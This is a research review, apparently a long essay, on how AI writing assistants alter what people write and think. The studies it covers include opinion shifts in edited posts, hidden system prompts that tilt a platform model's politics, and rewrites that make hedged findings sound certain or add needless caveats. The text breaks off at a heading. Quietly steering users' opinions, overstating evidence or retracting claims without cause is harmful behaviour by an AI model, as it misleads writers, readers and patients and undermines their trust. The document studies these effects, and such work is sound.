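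Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said they preferred it because it reflected their opinion better. Yet Röttger and colleagues found that the AI versions gave readers a less accurate picture of the writers, judged against what the writers had reported about themselves.

In follow-up studies, warning writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme didn't make them edit more. Giving the model a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance didn't help much either. Extremity rose 6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

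Choosing among several drafts worked better. The researchers trained reward models on readers' ratings and used them to pick the draft whose position seemed closest to the writer's own. This cut the increase to 3.4 points, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. Writers had liked how confident and clear the usual AI drafts made them seem, and the selected drafts weakened both effects.

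In an experiment with about 8,000 readers, the AI paragraphs were slightly more persuasive, moving opinions 1.4 points further than the human paragraphs did. The advantage was 2.9 points where AI had most changed readers' impressions of the writer, and there was no clear advantage where it had changed them least. However, AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so part of the larger advantage may come from comparing the AI paragraphs with unconvincing human ones.

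### Writers can adopt the assistant's view

An assistant can also change what the writer thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-3 as they typed. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue either that it is good for society or that it is bad.

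Sentences by people who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to support the assistant's position as sentences by people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the assistant favourable to social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction. Both shifts in opinion were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

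On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without using any suggestion, so they hadn't simply accepted whatever the model wrote. But most thought the suggestions were balanced. Even among people who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% noticed that it favoured one side.

Interviews help explain how this happens. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people replays of their own sessions with a similar assistant. Suggestions often appeared before the writers had worked out what they thought, so the writers began judging the model's ideas and building on them. They still felt in control because they could always edit the text. Across 1,291 recorded sessions, people who saw a suggestion on a theme were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that people had accepted directly.

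Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues found similar effects on other issues in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). Participants' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position by about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Warnings about bias before or after the writing didn't prevent this, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The suggestions also affected attitudes more than reading finished arguments did.

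These experiments show that a one-sided assistant can change people's minds, but they don't show how often ordinary assistants do. The researchers set up the models to argue for one side, and the models offered ideas while people were still forming their opinions. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish a finished letter has already done most of the thinking about the issue, and may be harder to influence.

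### How small edits could add up

If many people use the same editor, each person may also read posts that it has shifted. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this with a mathematical model based on one that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. It works in rounds:

1. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1.
2. Everyone writes a post expressing their current opinion, and the editor changes its score from x to m·x + (1 − m)·ν. As before, m is the slope and ν is the neutral point toward which the editor pulls.
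3. Each person reads their neighbours' edited posts and takes a weighted average, giving more weight to people who influence them more.
4. Each person's new opinion is a mix of that average and their own initial opinion, and the next round begins.

The mix depends on stubbornness, λ, which is the weight a person gives to their initial opinion:

new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' edited posts

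If λ is 0.3 and m is 0.8, a person's initial opinion gets a weight of 0.3, their neighbours' real opinions get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the editor's neutral point gets the remaining 0.14. The editor therefore has the same effect as an extra neighbour whom everybody listens to and whose opinion never changes.

If the average opinion starts at 0.4 and the neutral point is 0.6, editing everyone's first post shifts the average post by (1 − 0.8) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04. The average opinion rises to 0.428 after one round and 0.444 after two, as people respond to edited posts and then write new posts that are edited too. It settles at about 0.464, a total rise of about 0.064, or 1.6 times the shift from a single edit.

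In general, the long-run shift equals the one-off shift multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

For this example, that is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.59. The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn, that everyone uses the editor, and that each person exerts as much influence in total as they receive. It also assumes that the edits follow a straight line, as in step 2.

The network can also reduce the shift. If people gave half the weight to their initial opinions, the multiplier would be 0.83, and the average opinion would move by 0.033. Even a large multiplier can produce a small change. With m at 0.95 and λ back at 0.3, the multiplier is about 2.1, but the one-off shift is only 0.01, so opinions move by about 0.02.

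Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on real networks from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The Twitter network had about 81,000 users. In the main simulations, 60% of users had Gemma 3 12B edit every post, and they estimated the effect of each edit from their earlier experiments. The long-run change in average opinion was up to 9.2 times the one-off shift. It was largest when people were easily influenced and when opinion was nearly balanced but leaned slightly against the side the editor favoured.

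The connections and measured edits are real, but the researchers assigned each user a random starting opinion and a level of stubbornness. They assumed that people update their views according to the formula and that anyone who adopts the editor publishes all its edits. The figure of 9.2 is the highest ratio across the settings they tried, not a prediction for a typical network. With the simple formula, a multiplier that large would require people to give their initial opinions only about a tenth of the weight.

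The simulations show that small shifts could accumulate if people behave this way. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to follow real users of a platform over time.

### What a platform can change

The company that installs an editor can change which way it shifts posts without retraining the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues added one of six sentences to Gemma 3 12B's system prompt, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views". As the sentence became more liberal, the shift toward Clinton grew and the shift toward Trump shrank. A user who pressed a button to improve a post would not see that sentence.

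The researchers found a related effect in a feature that people already use. On X, a button labelled "Explain this post" gives users background from Grok, the platform's model. The researchers recreated the feature using the instructions that X publishes for Grok. They had Grok explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, five times each. Each explanation had three claims, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each claim supported abortion, opposed it or was neutral.

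For posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with the post and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion, most claims agreed and 4% opposed. In the statistical analysis, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a post against abortion than one supporting abortion rights, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

X's instructions included four guidelines about content, and the researchers removed them one at a time. Without the third, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In that guideline, X tells Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", and to remain objective. "Based" is internet slang for being unafraid to hold unpopular views. In their announcement of the study, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026)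 blame the words about mainstream narratives. But the researchers removed the whole guideline, so "based" could also have contributed.

Unlike a rewrite, an explanation leaves the author's words on the page, and readers can see that Grok's points are separate. A one-sided explanation may mislead readers about abortion, but it doesn't make the author appear to say something they didn't. The audit therefore provides evidence about how much a platform's instructions matter, but little about how Grok would edit a post. It also covers only one topic, with posts from a dataset published in 2016.

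LinkedIn's "enhance your post" tool was much closer to the rewriting experiments, although Tsirtsis and colleagues tested their own prompts rather than LinkedIn's product. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that the company announced in July 2026 that it was replacing the tool with one that proofreads posts without changing the user's voice. LinkedIn presented this as part of a campaign against low-quality AI content and didn't mention political shifts. Proofreading should still give a model fewer chances to change an opinion, provided the model corrects only errors.

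European Union law probably doesn't prohibit these shifts, according to Tsirtsis and colleagues. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks, but the researchers doubt that nudging users' opinions would qualify. The Act's strict rules for systems intended to influence votes wouldn't cover an editing tool built to improve posts. Its labelling rules for AI-written text apply mainly to publications that inform the public on matters of public interest, and exempt text for which a person has taken editorial responsibility. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to address risks to free expression and civic discourse. Biased editing might fall under that duty, but researchers would first need to show that it causes such harm.

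## Cautious statements that come back more certain

Language models often make tentative sentences firmer when they rewrite them. The main evidence comes from Belem and colleagues, who had models reword short factual statements in which the degree of certainty matters.

Five models rewrote two sets of text. The first had 397 single-sentence findings from research papers in fields such as biology, psychology and computer science. The second had 800 sentences in which radiologists described chest X-rays. A classifier had labeled half of these uncertain and half certain. The models paraphrased each finding and also rewrote it as a New York Times journalist might. They paraphrased each X-ray sentence and also simplified it for a patient. A model judge then compared each rewrite with its original.

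In one report, a radiologist described extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to COPD. Both versions include the same observation and the same disease, so a reader checking only for those might miss the change. But a doctor who saw only the paraphrase might start treating COPD, when the original would have led them to keep looking for other causes.

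The table gives the share of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than the original.

| Model | Scientific paraphrase | News-style rewrite | X-ray paraphrase | X-ray simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
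| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it in both science and medicine. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on science, but in X-ray sentences it raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it. Llama was also balanced on science, but in X-ray sentences it lowered certainty in about 20% of cases and raised it in 12%.

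The Llama exception may depend on how certainty is measured. When Belem and colleagues repeated the analysis with one of the older classifiers, it rated 11.8% of Llama's X-ray paraphrases as more certain than the originals and only 1.2% as less certain. The older classifier agrees less well with human readers, but its results differ enough from the first analysis to leave in doubt whether Llama tends to raise or lower certainty.

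Most of the changes were small. The judge found a change in certainty in 44–75% of news-style rewrites, but called it clear in only 4–16%. Four of the five models still made more clear increases than clear decreases.

The wording of the prompts probably affected the results too. The prompt for scientific paraphrases included the instruction to "avoid copying phrases from the provided text", which discourages models from keeping a phrase such as "our results suggest". The X-ray paraphrase prompt had no such instruction. The simplification prompt included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, and four of the five models changed certainty less often when simplifying than when paraphrasing.

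Some of the news-style rewrites stated findings with more certainty than the researchers had. One group of researchers had written that their studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude, Gemini and Qwen wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" this, while GPT-5.4 nano kept the original phrase. Another finding was that the water-repelling properties of a channel in a cell were correlated with its activation. Gemini turned this correlation into a cause by writing that altering the properties "directly dictates" how the channels open and close.

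The same task sometimes softened a claim. Researchers had pointed to the "remarkable efficacy" of a way of delivering cancer drugs, but Claude wrote that it "shows promise".

### Could something simpler explain the increases?

A sentence with "may" has much more room to become more certain than one with "proves", so random rewording of mostly cautious sentences would look like a bias toward certainty. Belem and colleagues therefore compared equal numbers of the least and most certain scientific findings. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50 to 75% of the least certain findings and lowered it in 20 to 50% of the most certain. For X-ray sentences, the models generally raised certainty in 25 to 30% of the uncertain ones and lowered it in fewer than 16% of the certain ones. Llama was again an exception. It lowered the certainty of certain sentences at least as often as it raised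 that of uncertain ones.

Shorter rewrites gained certainty more often, perhaps because models drop hedges to save words. But length doesn't fully explain the change, since several models still raised certainty in about 45 to 55% of news-style rewrites that were within one word of the original's length. Randomness in word choice isn't the cause either, because removing it mainly led to more increases in certainty.

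The same judge found a change in certainty in 23.9% of the sentences that journalists had written about these findings, well below any model's rate. This suggests that the models were not simply imitating science journalism, which often drops caveats. The comparison is rough, though. The journalists had different aims and more context, and Belem and colleagues had kept only findings whose news version people had rated as a close match, which would tend to exclude the journalists' worst distortions.

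Larger models had the problem too, but not always in the same direction. Subtracting the increases from the totals in the paper gives the decreases:

| Model | News-style: rose | News-style: fell | X-ray paraphrase: rose | X-ray paraphrase: fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
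| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

The full-size GPT-5.4 made news-style sentences less certain twice as often as more certain, but did the reverse with X-ray sentences. In news-style sentences, the tendency to add certainty was weaker in larger Claude models but stronger in the larger Gemini model. This tendency is therefore common but not universal, and a writer can't assume that a bigger model from the same company will err the same way.

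Longer texts showed a similar pattern at lower rates. When models paraphrased or summarised 500 academic abstracts, certainty changed in 15 to 25% of the claims the judge could match, and rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. In full X-ray findings, certainty changed in only 2 to 5% of sentences. Belem and colleagues treat these results only as initial evidence.

### Summaries that go beyond the study

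A summary can also overstate a finding by widening its scope. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three ways to broaden a conclusion:

- dropping the limits on who or what it covers, so that a result about some patients becomes a statement about patients in general
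- moving from the past tense to the present, so that "did not result in" becomes "does not increase"
- turning a result into a recommendation

One trial concluded that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omits the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and adds the word "safe", which isn't in the trial's conclusion.

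Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of at least one of these kinds. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for summaries of the abstracts, 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 46 of DeepSeek's. When they told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, ChatGPT-4o's count rose to 80 and DeepSeek's to 87. Across the three prompts they tried, these three models added broad conclusions in 26 to 73% of cases.

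Claude models were the exception, and their summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. GPT-3.5 Turbo's didn't either, so newer models weren't always better.

Human experts summarized full medical articles much more cautiously than the models did. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for doctors. Press officers might have been less cautious than these experts, since they have more reason to exaggerate.

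A summary can broaden a claim without making it sound more certain. Many of the broadened summaries still contained words such as "suggests" and "may", so a check for missing hedges alone would not have caught them. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the least random setting reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but in the rewriting experiments, the least random setting made changes in certainty more common. The studies used different models and tasks, so the reason for these opposite effects isn't clear.

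*Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a possible reason for the broad summaries. It reports that models rated scientific conclusions, including sweeping ones without words such as "some" or "most", higher than both laypeople and experts did.

Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, analysed 44,946 machine-learning papers and found that hedging fell by 23% after ChatGPT's release. Many researchers now write with chatbots, but the field's topics and habits changed over the same years, so the fall may have other causes.

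Clinicians who correct notes drafted by AI add hedging more often than they remove it. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) covers 62,811 passages that clinicians replaced. They introduced hedging in 4,803 passages where the draft had none, and removed all hedging from 3,135. The drafts may have been too confident, or the clinicians may have known about uncertainties that the software could not detect.

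### Rewriting a text again and again

People often ask for several rounds of changes, and small shifts in each round could add up. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output for five rounds and compared every version with the original. For X-ray sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5's version was more certain than the original in 20% of cases after the first round and 40% after the fifth. The share of sentences that became less certain stayed roughly level for all the models. For scientific findings, certainty changed mostly in the first round.

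One sentence originally read that there "could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning fluid around the lungs. In a later version the effusions "may be present", and eventually they "are present". A careful editor might accept the small change from "could" to "may", but it was one step in turning a possibility into a diagnosis.

X-ray sentences may keep changing because they contain more hedges that a rewrite can remove. They had 4.84 words or phrases expressing doubt per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. This is only a correlation, and the two sets differ in many other ways.

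Other experiments with repeated rewriting have found drift. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes how small changes in wording and fact accumulate as models translate a text back and forth, generally doing more damage in longer chains. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models paraphrased human texts 15 times and settled into a few recurring versions. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) found that repeated rewriting pulls texts toward particular levels of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and that the pull is stronger for toxicity than for length.

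### Asking for a text that survives criticism

Some requests instead lead models to make scientific writing more cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. When asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none.

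In one case, the authors had written that summaries in the journal *eLife* simplify more than others, and their readability scores confirmed it. GPT-6 Astra rewrote this as "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". A reader of the rewrite would conclude that the authors had no evidence for a result they had measured.

Many of the changes toward caution were justified, however. Two PhD students checked 58 of the claims in GPT-6 Astra's most cautious rewrites against the full papers, and agreed that the model had changed 48. They both judged 28 of those changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. But when the students checked 60 caveats added by three models, they agreed that 36 contained nothing new to a careful reader.

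How much caution the models added depended on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the 12 models added more unsupported caveats than the original authors had, and three models stayed stable over three rounds of polishing the same paragraphs. Much of the caution returned when the prompt asked for scientific accuracy, even without mentioning reviewers. When models criticised a paragraph and then revised it in response, three recent GPT models retracted 11 to 25% of the original authors' claims in a single round.

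### One register or several?

The increase in certainty seems to conflict with the finding that models make essays more neutral. Both could be true if models move all writing toward the same confident, polite and impersonal register, which would make a cautious finding firmer and a furious letter calmer. The slope and neutral point used for stance scores can also describe this shift if the scores measure certainty instead of stance.

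Suppose the neutral point is 0.8 and the slope is 0.6, so each rewrite keeps 60% of a sentence's distance from 0.8. A tentative sentence at 0.3 would rise to 0.5, while a very firm one at 0.95 would fall only to 0.89. After five rewrites, the tentative sentence would have covered 92% of the distance to 0.8. With a slope of 0.9, it would have covered only 41% and would still be rising. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how the same pull, at different strengths, could produce both the early plateau for scientific findings and the steady rise for X-ray sentences.

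The results by source certainty partly support this idea. Most models made the least certain findings more certain and many of the most certain findings less certain, with more movement upward than downward, as expected if the neutral point is high. But random changes would also raise the least certain sentences and lower the most certain, so only the imbalance is evidence for the idea.

A fixed register also doesn't easily explain why Claude and Gemini raised certainty in about 20% of the findings that were already the most certain, since rewriting to a normal level of confidence wouldn't require it. In one of these findings, three in four participants "perceived" that alcohol advertisements broke an industry rule. Claude wrote that they "identified" the advertisements as breaking it, which implies that the participants were right.

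The contrast between polishing and review suggests that models have several registers and that the request helps select one. A model asked for journalism writes "scientists have discovered", and one asked to satisfy reviewers may write that the results "do not establish" something. A single answer can also combine confidence and caution. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether research questions from 40 newly accepted papers had already been studied. Of the 43 times that models described an earlier paper as answering all or nearly all of a question, 34 were wrong. Yet GPT-6 Astra said plainly that a question was still open in only 8% of its ordinary answers, although it judged 98% of the questions unstudied when it had to answer yes or no. This was advice rather than editing, but it would have left a researcher with too much confidence in other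 people's papers and too little in their own idea.

Evidence from opinion writing is mixed. In Röttger and colleagues' study, AI-assisted writers came across as more confident and less angry, as we would expect if AI assistance moved writers toward a single register, but they also came across as more extreme.

No published experiment appears to have tested both findings and opinions. Such an experiment would need to give the same models firm and tentative versions of each, with the same request, and score certainty and position separately. Many documents contain both kinds of statement. A doctor might write to a hospital board, "The new clinic may have reduced emergency admissions. Fund it for another year." If a chatbot returned "The new clinic has reduced emergency admissions. The board may wish to consider continued funding," it would have both overstated the evidence and weakened the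 request.

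## Where the shifts could come from in training

Researchers have measured these shifts much more thoroughly than they have explained them. The tendency to change claims could come from the text a model first learns to predict, its developer's sample answers, raters' preferences, or deliberate training in political neutrality. The model's own opinions could also influence its edits. Most of the evidence comes from models answering questions, so applying it to editing requires an inference.

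### Each genre has its usual wording

During pretraining, the first step of training, a model learns to predict text and also learns how each genre usually sounds. When someone asks for a newspaper version of a research finding, phrases common in newspapers become more probable, even if they overstate the finding.

Suppose a model is writing a newspaper sentence that links a food to an illness, and 60% of similar newspaper sentences use "causes" while 40% use "may cause". If the model picks words in proportion to these shares and ignores the draft, it will write "causes" 60% of the time. If it always picks the most likely wording, it will write "causes" every time. Real models take account of the draft, but they could still somewhat favor the most common wording. This would fit a result from Belem and colleagues, who found that the rate at which models changed certainty rose by 9 to 20% when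 they always picked the most likely next word.

If genre causes the shift, the shift should vary by genre. Science journalists tend to drop hedges, while radiologists have conventions for expressing degrees of doubt, and Belem and colleagues did find more changes in news-style sentences than in radiology sentences. They also offer another explanation for the gap. A model may have seen many versions of a general scientific claim during pretraining and may fall back on a familiar one, but it is unlikely to have seen the findings for a particular patient.

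But genre can't fully explain the shifts. Hedging is normal in academic prose, so a paraphrase of an academic finding should keep its hedges, yet on average the models raised the certainty of such findings more often than they lowered it. When writing in a news style, the models also changed the certainty of findings more often than journalists did.

Pretraining may also affect what a model produces when someone asks for neutral text. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), 11 models wrote supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. On some topics, every model's neutral passages were off-centre. The language of the prompt accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in their position, and the choice of model for 12%.

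Because the models shared this pattern, a likely source is the human-written text in each language, which developers collect from many of the same places. Similar methods in later training could also have produced it. A rewrite that makes a post more "neutral" by the models' standard could also move it toward one side. Flattening and directional shifts would then have the same cause.

### Sample answers that explain instead of argue

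Many of the sample answers that a model learns from respond to a stranger's question, where it makes sense to explain the issue, mention both sides and avoid "I". If the model keeps this style when editing, it would likely turn arguments into summaries and replace first-person statements with views attributed to unnamed critics and supporters. Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise essays, and some of the essays changed in this way.

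In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence. They collected politicians' posts from X and asked models to choose a stance on each: support, oppose, neutral or not sure. They compared three base models, which had only been through pretraining, with versions trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Neutral answers from the base model | Neutral answers after further training |
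|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Neutral answers became more common in all three model families. But the comparison can't show which part of the later training was responsible, because that training usually includes both sample answers and preference training. Base models are also bad at following instructions, so their choices may not mean much.

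Even after further training, at most a quarter of the answers were neutral. Across the larger group of models in the study, few neutral stances remained when Osman and colleagues reworded the question or had the model write a reply to the politician.

Sample answers may rarely cover particular disputes. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compares the political leanings of OLMo, a model with public training data, to the stances in that data on 32 US Supreme Court cases. The sample answers included relevant documents for only 15 cases, and the preference data for only 10. The paper reports no significant correlation between the model's leanings and the stances in either set, but with so few documents, it could easily have missed a real one. If sample answers make models sound balanced, they may do so mainly by teaching a general manner of answering.

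### How preference training changes the odds

Developers usually limit how far preference training can change a model, because one that pursues the reward model's score at any cost can end up producing strange text that happens to score well. A standard approach is to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the answers that the trained model gives. The number β sets how much weight this distance gets. The solution is

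new probability = starting probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward / β). If one answer scores higher than another by some gap, training multiplies the odds between them by e^(gap / β), so a small β turns a small gap into a large change. Actual training only approximates this solution.

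Some methods skip the reward model, but raters' preferences affect the result in much the same way. Rearranging the equation gives

reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant

and the constant cancels when comparing two answers to the same request. Direct preference optimization, which *DTO* (2026) credits to Rafailov and colleagues, puts this expression into the usual equation for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. It then adjusts the assistant directly until the equation predicts the raters' choices.

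### Two groups of raters and a neutral letter

Suppose that half of the raters want Mill Street closed to cars and half want it open. They score three letters about it from 0 to 1:

| Letter | Raters who want it closed | Raters who want it open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for closing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Argues against closing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the model starts out equally likely to write each of the three letters, it writes the neutral one about 33% of the time. With β at 0.05, the neutral letter's lead of 0.1 over each of the others multiplies its odds by e^(0.1 / 0.05) = e², or about 7.4. The model then writes it 7.4 / (7.4 + 1 + 1), or about 79%, of the time.

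Training on the average score makes the neutral letter the usual result because it is both groups' second choice. The letters also become less varied, as the chance that two requests get the same kind rises from 33% to 64%. Abdulhai and colleagues cite Murthy and colleagues (2025) as evidence that this kind of training may contribute to a loss of diversity, but that doesn't show that raters' political disagreements are responsible.

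The example assumes that raters reward content they find agreeable and ignore whether the letter is faithful to a draft. Suppose instead that the writer's draft argues for closing the street, and both groups add 0.2 to the score of the letter that keeps this position. That letter now averages 0.7 and its share rises to 87%, while the neutral letter gets 12%. So a modest reward for fidelity would reverse the result, if raters checked for it.

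Equal starting odds are also unrealistic for an edit, because the draft makes some letters much more likely than others. If the model starts with a 90% chance of arguing for closing, a 9% chance of being neutral and a 1% chance of arguing against, the original scores raise the neutral share to 42%, more than four times its starting level. Most letters would still argue for closing.

If the raters lean one way, the same process can produce a directional shift. With 70% of them in favour of closing, the letter for closing gets an average score of 0.66. If the model started out equally likely to write each letter, after training it would write the letter for closing about 77% of the time, the neutral letter 23%, and the letter against less than 1%. In this example, the neutral letter scores best only if neither side has more than 62.5% of the raters.

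The result also depends on whether people with opposing views both like neutral text. If both groups gave the neutral letter 0.4 instead of 0.6, its share would fall to about 6%. Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two coauthors found that prompting models to be more neutral produced answers that more users trusted, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. This supports the assumption for answers to political questions, but it may not hold for people's own writing. When Röttger and colleagues had models write opinions for people, those people often preferred versions that made them seem more extreme.

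### Reward models give hedged answers low scores

Averaging over raters could explain why opinions become neutral, but not why a cautious medical statement becomes firmer. Raters' dislike of hedges could explain that change. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) compared three versions of GPT-3: one with only pretraining, one that OpenAI had also trained on sample answers, and one with preference training as well. The first two used more hedges than boosters when answering questions, while the third used more boosters. Llama 2's base and chat models showed a similar reversal.

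Zhou and colleagues then tested a publicly available reward model on answers to questions about capital cities, using phrases such as "I think it's". These were the average scores:

| Type of answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| With a booster | 0.82 |
| With a hedge | −1.86 |

The reward model scored plain statements highest, and boosters lowered the score. Training with it should therefore encourage an assistant to delete "may" but not to add "clearly". Deleting a hedge is enough to make a text sound confident. In a quiz game experiment, people were willing to rely on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with boosters, but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones.

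The reward model's scores seem to exaggerate how much raters prefer plain answers to hedged ones. Plain answers score 5.89 points higher, and the usual equation for converting scores into choices predicts that raters would choose them more than 99% of the time. In the comparisons used to train the reward model, people chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. Those texts also differed in many other ways, so the 9% figure could understate how much people disliked the hedges themselves.

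These models date from 2023 or earlier, but more recent reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, the one Zhou and colleagues used and four newer ones. They compared direct answers with the same answers prefixed with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models tended to score wrong answers higher when they were stated directly. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

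The preference for direct answers turned out to be fairly easy to remove:

1. Fein and colleagues averaged the numbers inside a reward model for hedged answers, and did the same for direct ones.
2. They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that represents hedging.
3. They removed that direction from the model's internal numbers before it calculated a score.

Hedged answers then scored higher, and the reward models' general accuracy didn't drop significantly. The models still scored directness above hedging when they could identify which plain answer was correct, but otherwise they scored hedging higher.

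Some of the newer reward models also gave lower scores to long answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected an earlier preference for length. Training with these models could also encourage an assistant to cut hedges, since that saves words. But the long answers in the test averaged 477 words and the short ones 171, so the result may not apply to a change as small as replacing "may cause" with "causes".

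Developers sometimes use models instead of people to compare answers, so it matters whether ordinary models also mark down hedged writing. *Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 504 machine-learning papers, which Claude Opus 5 rewrote in a confident style and a hedged style, with instructions to keep the scientific content. Six other models reviewed both versions and gave the confident one the higher score 1.3 to 7 times as often as the hedged one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. It would have accepted the confident version and rejected the hedged one for 21% of the papers, and done the opposite for 2.8%.

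The hedged versions were extreme, though, with 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions lower than the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly higher. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed only particular words, adding hedges to confident papers lowered the scores from all three models they tested, while removing boosters had a smaller effect. As with the older reward model, the results showed most clearly that hedges lowered scores, with much less evidence that boosters raised them.

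A reviewer could have a good reason to react this way, since someone who reads that a method "appears" to work may reasonably conclude that the authors are less sure of it, even if the data are the same. The experiment also tested reviews, and the six models had no part in training an assistant.

Hedges in answers also differ from hedges in the text a model edits. "I'm not entirely sure" in an answer describes the limits of the answerer's own knowledge, while "may" in a radiologist's report describes the limits of the evidence. Reward models might score the first kind of hedge low without affecting the second. Belem and colleagues suggest that preference training could explain their results, but note that the earlier studies didn't examine rewriting and so don't establish preference training as the cause. A general bias against hedges also wouldn't explain why models add caution when someone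 asks for a paragraph that can withstand peer review.

### Training models to be politically even-handed

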